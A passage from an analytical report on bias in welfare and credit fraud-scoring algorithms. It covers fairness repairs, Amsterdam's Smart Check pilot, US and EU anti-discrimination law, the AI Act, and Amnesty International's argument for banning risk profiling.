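The covariance is zero if the groups have the same average score. The agency chooses λ, which sets how much prediction error it will accept for a smaller gap. Suppose one set of weights has an error of 0.200 and a covariance of 0.05, and another has an error of 0.204 and a covariance of 0.01. With λ at 0.05, the first set has the lower total (0.2025 against 0.2045), and with λ at 0.2, the second set does (0.206 against 0.210).

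*Adversarial debiasing*, which the celebrity-photo experiment tested on an outlier detector, instead penalises the model when a second model can predict people's groups. Both methods use group membership only in training. They require access to the training process, as Samad and colleagues point out, so an agency that buys a finished model can't apply them itself. As with FairOD, a covariance penalty can be zero while flag rates differ between groups.

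### Setting a separate cutoff for each group

The agency can instead leave the score unchanged and set a separate cutoff for each group to equalise the flag rates or the error rates. This requires no retraining and works on a supplier's model, but the agency must know a person's group to decide whether to flag them. The agency may also flag only one of two people who have the same score but come from different groups.

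Reversing predictions reduces accuracy only slightly if the people affected have close to a 50% chance of being real cases. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) calculates the loss for a yes-or-no prediction. If someone has a probability p of being a real case, reversing the best prediction adds |2p − 1| expected errors. That is 0.04 for a person with a 52% chance and 0.8 for a person with a 90% chance. If an agency scoring 1,000 people accepts a drop in accuracy of half a percentage point, it can allow five extra expected errors, enough to reverse 125 predictions at 52%. If all 125 were flags in a group of 500, that group's flag rate would fall by 25 percentage points.

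On two standard research datasets, one on credit and one on health, Dai and colleagues could eliminate the gap in positive predictions between groups while losing less than half a point of accuracy. On a third dataset, of census records, accuracy fell by slightly more than two points. When the goal is equal flag rates, their method amounts to using a separate cutoff for each group, because it reverses the decisions closest to the cutoff in each one, though they present it as a search for the fairest model.

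Fraud offices usually flag people whose chance of an error is well below 50%, so the loss from changing the variables, weights or cutoffs is better measured by how many more errors the office misses. If an office moves ten checks from people in one group with a 30% risk to people in another with a 25% risk, it can expect to find 2.5 errors instead of 3.

### What the repairs cost in recent tests

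Achterhold and colleagues compared four of these repairs on the same 678 jobseekers, of whom they kept 30% for testing.

| | Accuracy | Share predicted to find work: women minus men | False positive rate: women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official model, rebuilt | 67% | 19 points | 19 points |
| New logistic regression, no repair | 69% | 30 points | 23 points |
| Profiles that hide sex | 64% | 9 points | 6 points |
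| Reweighted cases | 66% | 10 points | 9 points |
| Limit on covariance | 66% | 12 points | 0 points |
| Separate cutoffs | 65% | 3 points | 3 points |

A false positive here is someone the model wrongly predicted would find work, and who could have missed out on help as a result. The share of women who actually found work was 9 points higher than the share of men, so the unrepaired models exaggerated a real difference. Every repair shrank the gaps but lowered accuracy by three to five points.

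Accuracy is a poor measure of what these repairs sacrifice. About two-thirds of the jobseekers didn't find work, so a rule that predicted failure for everybody would have been about as accurate as any of the repaired models. The test group also had only about 200 people, so three points of accuracy is about six people. The chance of ranking someone who found work above someone who didn't is more informative. It was 0.64 for the unrepaired regression and 0.63 with reweighting or the profiles, but only 0.56 with the limit on covariance, a drop that an agency working down a ranked list would notice.

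In a larger test on the lender's data, reweighting raised the ratio of favourable decisions to 0.85 and lowered the score on the same ranking measure by 1.1 points, according to Alcarva. Adversarial debiasing brought the ratio to 0.84 with a ranking score of 0.765, still above the 0.734 of the plain logistic regression. Samad and colleagues, most of whom work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil rights group, report a smaller gain in mortgage lending, where a related training method cut racial disparities in approvals by 13% without loss of accuracy.

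All these tests use data from one source to compare results with and without a repair. They can't show whether the improvement will last when the applicants change or the model starts to affect real decisions.

### Searching among equally accurate models

An agency may be able to reduce a disparity without giving up any accuracy. Retraining a model on a slightly different random sample often produces nearly the same accuracy but different decisions about individuals, and sometimes a smaller disparity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that nearly every algorithm with a disparate impact has a less discriminatory alternative, and that businesses should make a reasonable effort to find one. The agency uses group membership to choose between models, but the chosen model doesn't need group membership as an input.

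Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, worked out when different base rates make some disparity unavoidable. They measure a rule's usefulness as its true positive rate minus λ times its false positive rate, where λ is the relative cost of wrong flags. A rule with equal flag rates can be at least as useful as the current one if the current one scores no higher than:

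1 − min(n₁ ÷ n₊, λ × n₂ ÷ n₋) × (b₁ − b₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, b₁ and b₂ are their base rates (with b₁ the higher), and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people with and without an error. For the invented agency in the first section, with λ at 1, the limit is 0.95. The agency's actual score is 0.38, so the difference in base rates doesn't rule out equal flag rates at the same usefulness. But the calculation assumes perfect knowledge of who made an error, so although a fairer rule could exist in principle, people may not be able to build one.

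*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) distinguishes three ways to explore the near-equally accurate models. One can list them all, which is rarely feasible, draw a sample of them, or search directly for a model with the desired property. Sampling works like this:

1. Set the lowest acceptable accuracy. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) reports that firms often accept a loss of one or two percentage points, or any result within the current model's margin of error.
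2. Retrain many times on different random samples and discard models below the limit.
3. Measure the disparity of the others on data that played no part in training, and pick the lowest.
4. Measure the winner again on a third set of data, because it probably won partly by luck.

Laufer and colleagues did this with up to 100 models on US census records. As they trained more models, the chosen model's disparity on fresh data fell on average, with no loss of usefulness. The chance that the chosen model was really the best of the candidates also fell. Fresh data are essential because a complex enough model can memorise the cases used to judge it and look both accurate and fair.

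Retraining the model more times brings quickly diminishing returns. If disparities among retrained models average 10 points and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten models will have a disparity of about 8.5 points, the best of 100 about 7.5 and the best of 1,000 about 6.8. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a rule for when to stop. The developer decides beforehand what a smaller disparity is worth and what another model costs, then stops once the expected gain is worth less than the cost. The method uses the models trained so far to calculate an upper limit on that gain, which the developer can show to a court. On credit and housing data, each new model after about the sixtieth improved the result by only hundredths of a per cent. The limit applies to only one way of training,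 however, and different variables might reduce the disparity much more.

Sampling also finds smaller reductions in disparity than a directed search. On the small credit dataset, Dai and colleagues estimate that retraining many models and choosing the fairest one within two points of the best accuracy could cut the disparity by 46%. The directed search eliminated the disparity and lowered accuracy by less than half a point. But it could change any individual decision, even if no ordinary model would produce the resulting set of decisions, and no agency would have that freedom.

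Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, are more sceptical about decisions with a fixed number of places, which inspectors usually face. If 25 claims contain errors and an agency can check ten, it can choose ten claims with errors in about 3.3 million ways, all equally productive. In a case study of places in a health programme, models of nearly equal accuracy missed many of the less discriminatory selections. Such models often miss the same people, and decision makers normally select the highest scorers. A lottery weighted by score would produce more varied selections. However, the equally productive choices are known only afterwards, so the study partly counts selections that nobody could have identified in advance.

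*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes a statistical test that agencies can use when they know outcomes only for the people they checked. It tests whether a better alternative exists, meaning one that is at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair, and better on one of these counts. In *The Fair Lending Model*, which draws on 35 interviews about US lending, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) found that regulated lenders always had a team responsible for preventing discrimination, but that their searches for fairer models varied widely. Routine inspections by regulators had been the main reason lenders did this work, and benefit agencies seldom face anything similar.

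### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Amsterdam tried reweighting on real welfare applications. Caseworkers send suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to city figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the initial screening from caseworkers. The city wanted it to flag fewer people and be right more often, and hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

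The model used 15 variables, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out sex, nationality, age and postcode. An advisory council that included welfare recipients had persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to omit age. In March 2022 the council called for an end to the project, arguing that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

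Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations. As Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains, the city had labelled more than half of the training cases "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city also admitted that the labels were open to interpretation. It set the cutoff at a score of 0.56, which looks like a 56% chance that an application deserves investigation but probably meant a much lower one. If half the training cases and 7% of real applications deserve it, the odds need adjusting:

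(0.56 ÷ 0.44) × (0.07 ÷ 0.93) ≈ 0.096, or a chance of about 9%

On the same assumptions, the real chance would reach 56% only at a score of 0.94. The correction is rough because 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged and the past investigations were not a random sample of applications.

### The first test and the reweighting

The city chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, so that the burden of needless investigations would be spread evenly. Lighthouse Reports published several measures for the original model:

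| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | 1.5 |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% | 1.3 |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% | 1.7 |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% | 0.8 |

The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the others were labeled "investigation worthy". The city's measure, like LinkedIn's, therefore shows a smaller gap than the false positive rate in the third row. Dutch applicants were worse off on the last measure. The city rejected that measure because it thought the measure had more to do with efficiency than with the effect on vulnerable groups.

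For the first test, the city ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, whose mistakes affected women and Dutch nationals more often but were less unequal overall than the model's.

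The city then reweighted the training cases. It gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less among the cases worth investigating, and did the opposite among the rest. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of each group. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers, the Pulitzer Center reports.

The repair substantially widened the gap between groups in the share of flags that were wrong, as expected when base rates differ. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that difference grew too. The city had not looked at parenthood and did not try to correct the difference between men and women. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that equal treatment of migrants overall would not guarantee it for migrant women.

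### The 2023 pilot

The city went ahead with a live pilot in 2023, in which the model scored nearly 1,600 applications. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June–August, while *Researchworthiness*, the city's description of the model in the Algorithm Register, gives April–July. That description was written before the results came in, and it presents the model as more accurate than staff and fairer on almost every sensitive characteristic.

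In the pilot, Smart Check wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. The nationality gap reversed, so that Dutch applicants now had the higher share of wrong flags. Apart from fairness, the model also failed at the job it was built for, because it sent more people to investigation than caseworkers had and was barely more likely to pick applications that warranted investigation.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project in November 2023. He said later that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot in which the algorithm showed "enormous bias". The pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, said the team could not rule out that the model discriminated, but he would have liked about 12 more months to improve it. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

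The journalists could check only part of this. Privacy law kept them from seeing individual records, so they designed tests for the city to run and received totals. They saw no sign of manipulation, but the city couldn't reproduce its split of the data into training and test cases. Its new figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the conclusions were the same.

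### Why the gaps may have reversed

The low cutoff explains the excess of flags well, and Lighthouse Reports considers that problem easy to fix. It is less clear whether the cutoff also reversed the gaps. A lower cutoff flags applicants with more ordinary records, and if more of them are women or Dutch, the balance of wrong flags can shift. The city could test this without another pilot. It should already have the verdicts it needs, because everyone who scored above a stricter cutoff also scored above 0.56.

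Reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality once the mix of applicants changed. It explains the gap between the sexes less well, because the city had not reweighted by sex. In the test, men were still at a disadvantage after the reweighting, but in the pilot women were at a disadvantage. Something else probably changed between the test and the pilot, such as the applicants or how staff judged them.

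Investigators' verdicts could produce this pattern without any change in the model. A flag counts as wrong only if an investigator clears the applicant, so if investigators cleared Dutch applicants more readily than others, more flags on Dutch applicants would count as wrong. The caseworkers' errors also seemed to fall on Dutch nationals, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

Chance may also have contributed. Suppose half the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women. If the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women, a gap at least that large would still arise by chance about one time in six. If both rates were twice as high, the probability would be about one in thirty.

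### What the failure shows about repairs

De Zwart concludes that the city used every recommended tool on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". Like Amnesty, he objects to profiling itself, and no pilot result could settle that objection. The pilot does show that a repair can pass a careful test on past applications and fail to hold a few months later. This is a narrower conclusion than the one critics draw from the reversal, which is that bias repairs don't work. The favourable results from Austria and the lender also come from tests on past data, so they may not hold in use either.

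But one pilot can't show that reweighting fails in general, especially when the cutoff was badly set, the labels came from earlier suspicion and no unrepaired version of the model ran alongside it. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits algorithms, asks why people hold them to a higher standard than caseworkers and argues that progress requires trial and error. His argument is partly fair, but the errors harm welfare applicants. The city could have run the corrected model for a year without acting on its scores and had staff check a random sample of applications. This would have taken more staff time, but it would have tested the repair without sending extra people to investigators with power over their benefits.

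Amsterdam went back to selection by caseworkers, which its own test had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that going back was also a decision. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times.

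## When unequal flagging is unlawful

The discrimination law that applied to Smart Check also applies to Amsterdam's caseworkers. Both US and European courts allow unequal flagging if the organisation has a good enough reason for the rule that causes it. But US and European law divide the burden of proof differently, and since 2025 the US government has been trying to abandon this test wherever it can.

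### One flagging rule under two tests

Suppose the invented benefit agency from the first section adds points when a claimant shares an address with another household. Group B is an ethnic minority whose members share homes more often. If the agency dropped this variable, retrained the score and made the same 570 checks, it would get these results:

| | Current rule | Without the variable |
|---|---|---|
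| Group A flagged | 450 (5.0%) | 490 (5.4%) |
| Group B flagged | 120 (12.0%) | 80 (8.0%) |
| Real cases found | 228 | 222 |

The variable helps the agency find six more cases. Without it, group B's flag rate would fall from 2.4 times group A's to about 1.5 times.

US disparate impact law goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about an employer that required a high-school diploma for jobs people could do without one. The test has three steps:

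1. The claimant identifies a practice and shows that it causes a disparity. Here that means the points for a shared address and the difference they make to flag rates.
2. The organisation shows that it needs the practice. The agency can reply that living arrangements affect what people are entitled to, and that the variable helps it find errors.
3. The claimant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would meet the same need. The retrained score is the obvious candidate, but the agency will answer that it misses six cases.

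The European test, as set out in the EU's Race Equality Directive, also has three parts, and Britain's Equality Act uses much the same one:

1. The rule puts members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage.
2. It has a legitimate aim. Paying people the right amount qualifies, but saving money alone does not. Amnesty International cites rulings in which the EU's Court of Justice rejected purely budgetary reasons.
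3. The means are appropriate and necessary. The variable is appropriate if it helps to find errors. It is necessary only if no less harmful method would achieve the aim.

Once a European claimant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the agency has to prove that the rule is justified and that no suitable alternative exists. That would be difficult when a retrained score finds 222 cases instead of 228. In the US, the claimant has to identify the alternative, which usually requires access to the model and its data, so the same rule could survive a challenge there and fail in Europe.

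Neither US nor EU law sets a fixed threshold for the disparity. US courts consider whether chance could explain it and whether it is large enough to matter, using the four-fifths rule only as a guide. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), a sex discrimination case before the EU's Court of Justice, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women had worked long enough to claim unfair dismissal. The court doubted that the gap was large enough, but said a smaller one might count if it persisted for years. If a court compared only the shares of each group that were not flagged, it might likewise overlook a large difference in flag rates. The Court of Justice has since taken a broader view of ethnic discrimination, holding in *CHEZ* (2015) that a "particular disadvantage" need not be an especially serious one. That case concerned a Bulgarian company that installed electricity meters out of reach in a mostly Roma district.

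European authorities also have a duty to look into complaints. According to the Council of Europe's *Non-Discrimination and Equality*, they should take all reasonable measures, including an effective and independent investigation, to find out whether an outcome was discriminatory. This is harder for an agency that has never measured its flag rates by group.

### When separate cutoffs become disparate treatment

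If the agency equalised flag rates by raising group B's cutoff, one person could be flagged and another with the same score not flagged, solely because of their ethnicity. This is disparate treatment in the ordinary sense, even though the purpose is to help a disadvantaged group.

US employment law has expressly banned different cutoffs by race or sex on job tests since 1991. Public bodies are also bound by the Constitution, and courts rarely uphold racial classifications under it. European law allows some measures that compensate for past disadvantage, but courts interpret this allowance narrowly. In 2011 the Court of Justice struck down an exception that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums when statistics supported the difference.

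An agency takes less risk if it uses group membership only to choose between models before putting one into use, because everyone with the same record then gets the same score. Timing also matters. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a promotion test after seeing that too few Black candidates had done well, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would lose a disparate impact case if it kept the results. Candidates had taken that test and expected the results to count. People are unlikely to have the same claim to a version of a fraud score that nobody has used yet.

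### The US retreat from disparate impact

In April 2024, US agencies promised to enforce these rules against algorithms. The Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) warned that automated systems can "correlate data with protected classes" and said existing laws applied to them. A year later, President Trump's executive order 14281 made it federal policy to "eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so the order's effect depends on which law covers the score.

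The biggest change so far is in credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate, and from 1977 the regulation that implements it included an "effects test" for disparate impact, which applied even to neutral variables in credit scores. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which now writes the regulation, removed the test in April 2026. Its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) argues that the statute contains no language about effects, unlike others under which the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims. The old regulation relied instead on congressional committee reports. One of them, from 1976, did say that courts and agencies were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices, and it cited *Griggs*.

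The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit law covers disparate impact, and since 2024 US courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that the new rule took effect on 21 July and that it is unclear whether courts will agree with it. On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts group of community developers sued to overturn the rule, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers. It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Borrowers generally have five years to sue under the credit law, so a lender that stops testing its scores now risks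 liability if courts reject the rule.

Disparate impact claims are more secure in housing because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers them. The housing department can stop bringing cases or repeal its own regulations, but only Congress or the Court can abolish the claim. The Act also applies to mortgages, so mortgage lenders still face these claims whatever happens to the credit rule.

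People flagged by benefit agencies have much less protection. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, such as state unemployment insurance. Since a 2001 Supreme Court ruling, individuals can sue under it only for intentional discrimination. That left federal agencies to enforce the rules against disparate impact, and the executive order directed them to stop. In December 2025 the Justice Department deleted the disparate impact provisions from its own Title VI regulations.

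Title VI doesn't cover the federal government's own programmes. The IRS is bound by the Constitution, which forbids only intentional discrimination, so Black taxpayers would find it very hard to challenge their higher audit rates in court. Gilman likewise concludes that US law will generally remedy biased outcomes only if they are intentional, and intent is less likely and harder to prove when an algorithm is involved.

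State laws remain in force. Fourteen state attorneys general said in September 2026 guidance that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending, housing and other areas (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has adopted its own disparate impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association is suing to block. The industry thinks the rule forces lenders into race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). This objection is serious if lenders can comply only by setting separate cutoffs, but much weaker if they can comply by dropping a variable of little value or choosing a fairer model.

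### What the EU's AI Act covers

EU discrimination law has gaps too. The Race Equality Directive covers social security but not differences in treatment based on nationality. The EU directive on disability, age and religion covers only employment, so benefit claimants have to rely mainly on national law and the European Convention on Human Rights.

The AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. The version adopted in 2024 classes three relevant uses as high-risk: assessing people's eligibility for public benefits, scoring their creditworthiness, and setting prices or assessing risk for life and health insurance. Developers of these systems must manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. Public bodies, lenders and life and health insurers must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. Under the amended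 timetable, these duties apply to benefit and credit scores from December 2027 because they are stand-alone systems.

The Act's list of high-risk uses excludes some fraud scores and may cover others. The entry on creditworthiness excludes AI that detects financial fraud, so a bank's credit score is high-risk but its fraud score isn't. The entry on benefits has no such exclusion and covers systems that authorities use to assess eligibility or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. An agency could argue that its score does none of these things because it only selects files for a caseworker. Claimants could reply that the purpose of an investigation is to decide whether to reduce or reclaim a benefit. The claimants' reading seems better, since the agency's would exempt most of the systems that have caused scandals, but the dispute will probably remain open at least until the duties apply.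 Scores that select people for tax audits are not on the list. Law enforcement is on it, but the Act's preamble excludes administrative work by tax authorities from that category.

The Act also covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs. Its preamble excludes those based on rules "defined solely by natural persons", so a points table that officials write from experience is not AI under the Act. DUO's table is harder to classify, because DUO used data on 934 students to set the weights, but nobody knows how it used them. CAF's score may also be in doubt. Its weights come from data, but the European Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines place some uses of logistic regression outside the definition.

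Amnesty International objects to the exclusion because developers could escape regulation by converting a neural network into an equivalent set of rules. This loophole is probably narrower than Amnesty fears, since a machine would still have derived the rules. Tables that people wrote themselves are a more important gap, because they can produce disparities as large as a trained model's. Discrimination and data protection law still apply to these tables, as they did to DUO's, but the AI Act doesn't require an agency to test them beforehand.

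### Data protection rulings on scores

The GDPR gives people a general right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and affect them significantly. In December 2023, the Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA* that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank using it "draws strongly" on it. The court rejected the argument by SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision.

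The ruling weakens the defence that a human always decides. It does not settle whether a fraud flag counts, because the flag must also have a legal or similarly serious effect on the person. Suspending a benefit during an investigation would probably qualify, but a single request for a payslip probably wouldn't. Officials may also add to the problem when they review cases. The Council of Europe notes that in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, staff who reviewed the highest-scoring applications weren't told the reasons for the scores and tended to rely on ethnic stereotypes.

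A February 2025 ruling concerned a mobile phone company that had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how her data had been used. A formula alone would not be enough, but it might be enough to say how different data would have changed the result. For someone who suspects a proxy, that explanation may be more useful than the source code. If an agency had to tell a claimant that she would not have been flagged at a different address, she would know which variable to challenge. If a company claims that the details are a trade secret, a court or regulator must see them and decide what to disclose.

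### Amnesty's case for a ban

Amnesty wants to go further than any of these laws. *Automating Suspicion*, published in June 2026, draws on 133 academic publications to argue that risk profiling in policing, migration and social security always violates human rights. The argument runs as follows:

1. Risk profiles treat protected groups unequally even without sensitive variables, because past discrimination has affected almost every characteristic that governments record.
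2. Such treatment is discrimination unless it is necessary for a legitimate aim and in proportion to it. Where ethnicity is at stake, only "very weighty reasons" will do.
3. Profiles can't meet this standard. They rely on correlations with no proven cause, predict individual behaviour badly, and haven't been shown to reduce fraud or crime.
4. They do grave harm, which neither technical repairs nor human review can prevent.
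5. States have alternatives, such as random checks, simpler rules and better help for claimants.

Amnesty concludes that states should ban these systems, whether they use learned weights or handwritten rules, even if a person makes the final decision. Its researcher Alexander Laufer told Computer Weekly that it is "impossible to design an objective or neutral risk profiling algorithm" (*Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems*, 2026).

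Unequal treatment is very common in such systems, and nearly every profile may be unfair to somebody, but Amnesty's claim that governments "inevitably" target historically oppressed groups is an overstatement. In the simulated US tax audits, a rule that prioritized the largest predicted underpayments selected Black claimants about a quarter as often as other claimants. The British model for benefit advances flagged people who reported an illness about a third as often as people who didn't.

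### Losses to fraud

Amnesty accepts that preventing fraud is a legitimate aim but suspects that governments exaggerate the problem. It quotes Lighthouse Reports, which found that consulting firms put welfare fraud at nearly 5% of spending while some national auditors put it at 0.2% to 0.4%. Amnesty also argues that international courts don't accept "the possibility of some abuse" as a reason for unequal treatment.

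Wrong payments are common, although deliberate fraud by claimants may well be rare. CAF found large, long-running overpayments in 18% of randomly chosen files, and 9.7% of Universal Credit spending in 2024–25 was overpaid. Many overpayments are honest mistakes, and finding them early spares claimants a larger debt. An agency therefore has a better case for looking for errors than for looking for fraud, provided it does not treat the people it finds as suspected fraudsters.

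The biggest losses support profiling less than they seem to. Gilman cites an official estimate that thieves took $100–135 billion from US unemployment insurance during the pandemic, or 11–15% of payments. Much of this was organised crime using stolen identities and automated claims, against which a score based on household size or language would be of little use. Checking whether the same bank account appears on 50 claims would be much more effective, and Amnesty allows checks based on such concrete evidence.

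### Limited staff

Amnesty's weakest premise is that DUO's selection failed because more than 60% of the students it picked had done nothing wrong. Random checks found misuse in under 4% of cases, but Amnesty dismisses this comparison, arguing that almost any targeted selection will beat a random one when fraud is rare. That is mistaken, because if DUO had picked students with even-numbered birthdays, it would still have found misuse in about 4% of cases. Rarity explains why most flags are wrong, but a tenfold improvement over random checks requires some information about who is breaking the rules.

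DUO's 2014 figures show what replacing targeted visits with random ones would involve. This calculation assumes that 22% of the honest students visited at random would have a non-European background, the same as their share of all recipients:

| | Targeted visits | Same number of random visits | Random visits until 100 cases are found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 257 | 257 | 2,778 |
| Cases of misuse found | 100 | 9 | 100 |
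| Honest students visited | 157 | 248 | 2,678 |
| Of these, non-European background | about 71 | about 55 | about 590 |

With a fixed number of inspectors, random selection would spare about 16 honest students with a non-European background a visit, but DUO would find 91 fewer cases of misuse and visit about 107 more honest students from other backgrounds. If DUO kept visiting students at random until it had found as much misuse, it would visit far more honest students in every group. DUO's findings of misuse may be unreliable, but most would have to be wrong to reverse the comparison.

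Amnesty's reply is stronger on the law. States must guarantee equal treatment even if it costs more, so an agency can't defend a discriminatory profile simply by pointing to its budget. Amnesty also argues that a higher hit rate doesn't necessarily mean less fraud, because people may change their behaviour or the checks may deter nobody. It is fair to ask for better evidence, but random checks would have to meet the same standard, and finding and stopping an overpayment is a benefit even if fraud doesn't fall overall.

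Dutch institutions disagree on profiling. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights assesses it case by case. Under its 2025 framework, the Institute considers whether a profile finds more violations than random checks alone. The state commission on discrimination recommends random selection and found little convincing evidence that profiling is more efficient.

### Correlation as suspicion

Amnesty argues that checking people based on a profile punishes them for belonging to a group. It cites the Dutch tax office, which treated high healthcare costs as a sign of risk and so checked chronically ill people more often. Amnesty says high costs don't cause fraud. But if people can deduct those costs from their tax, a larger claim contains more items that could be wrong. That could justify asking for receipts, but not treating the person as a suspect.

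Amnesty also relies on the legal scholar Sonja Starr, who points out that the US Supreme Court does not accept group averages as a defence of race or sex discrimination. In the passage Amnesty cites, however, Starr also writes that statistical generalisations are not forbidden in general, and that it would be "hard to imagine government functioning" without them. The passage therefore supports a ban on using ethnicity itself, but doesn't extend easily to every variable that correlates with it.

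A more relevant case, which Amnesty cites, is *D.H. and others v. Czech Republic*, in which the European Court of Human Rights considered tests that had sent large numbers of Roma children to special schools. The court declined to rule on whether the tests were scientifically valid, but held that such contested results could not justify the difference in treatment. A court could apply the same reasoning to a profile that nobody has validated, but less easily to one that an agency has checked against a random sample.

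### What would replace the scores

A ban would also have to deal with selection by people. DUO's officials added more to the disparity than its points table did, and Amsterdam's caseworkers were also biased. Amnesty's definition of risk profiling includes an official's undocumented judgement, but the ban it proposes covers "systems". A government could comply by replacing its scores with caseworkers' instincts, which could make the disparity worse and leave less data for detecting it.

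Amnesty's recommendations on the alternative are not quite consistent. Amnesty suggests random selection, but it also says that states should investigate fraud only on concrete, individual evidence, which a randomly chosen person's file doesn't contain. The two recommendations are compatible if random checks are treated as routine verification and an investigation begins only when a check finds such evidence.

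The case for a ban is stronger in policing and migration than in social security. A benefit agency can check a random sample of claims and learn roughly how often each group makes errors. Police can't search random homes to measure crime, and arrest records partly reflect where officers have been looking. Migration officials who refuse a visa never learn whether the applicant would have gone home on time. In 2025 the scientific advisory board of the Dutch police recommended that the force stop trying to predict individual behaviour. The police leadership called the advice understandable but rejected it, saying it could not ignore developments in AI. The EU's AI Act already forbids predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of them.
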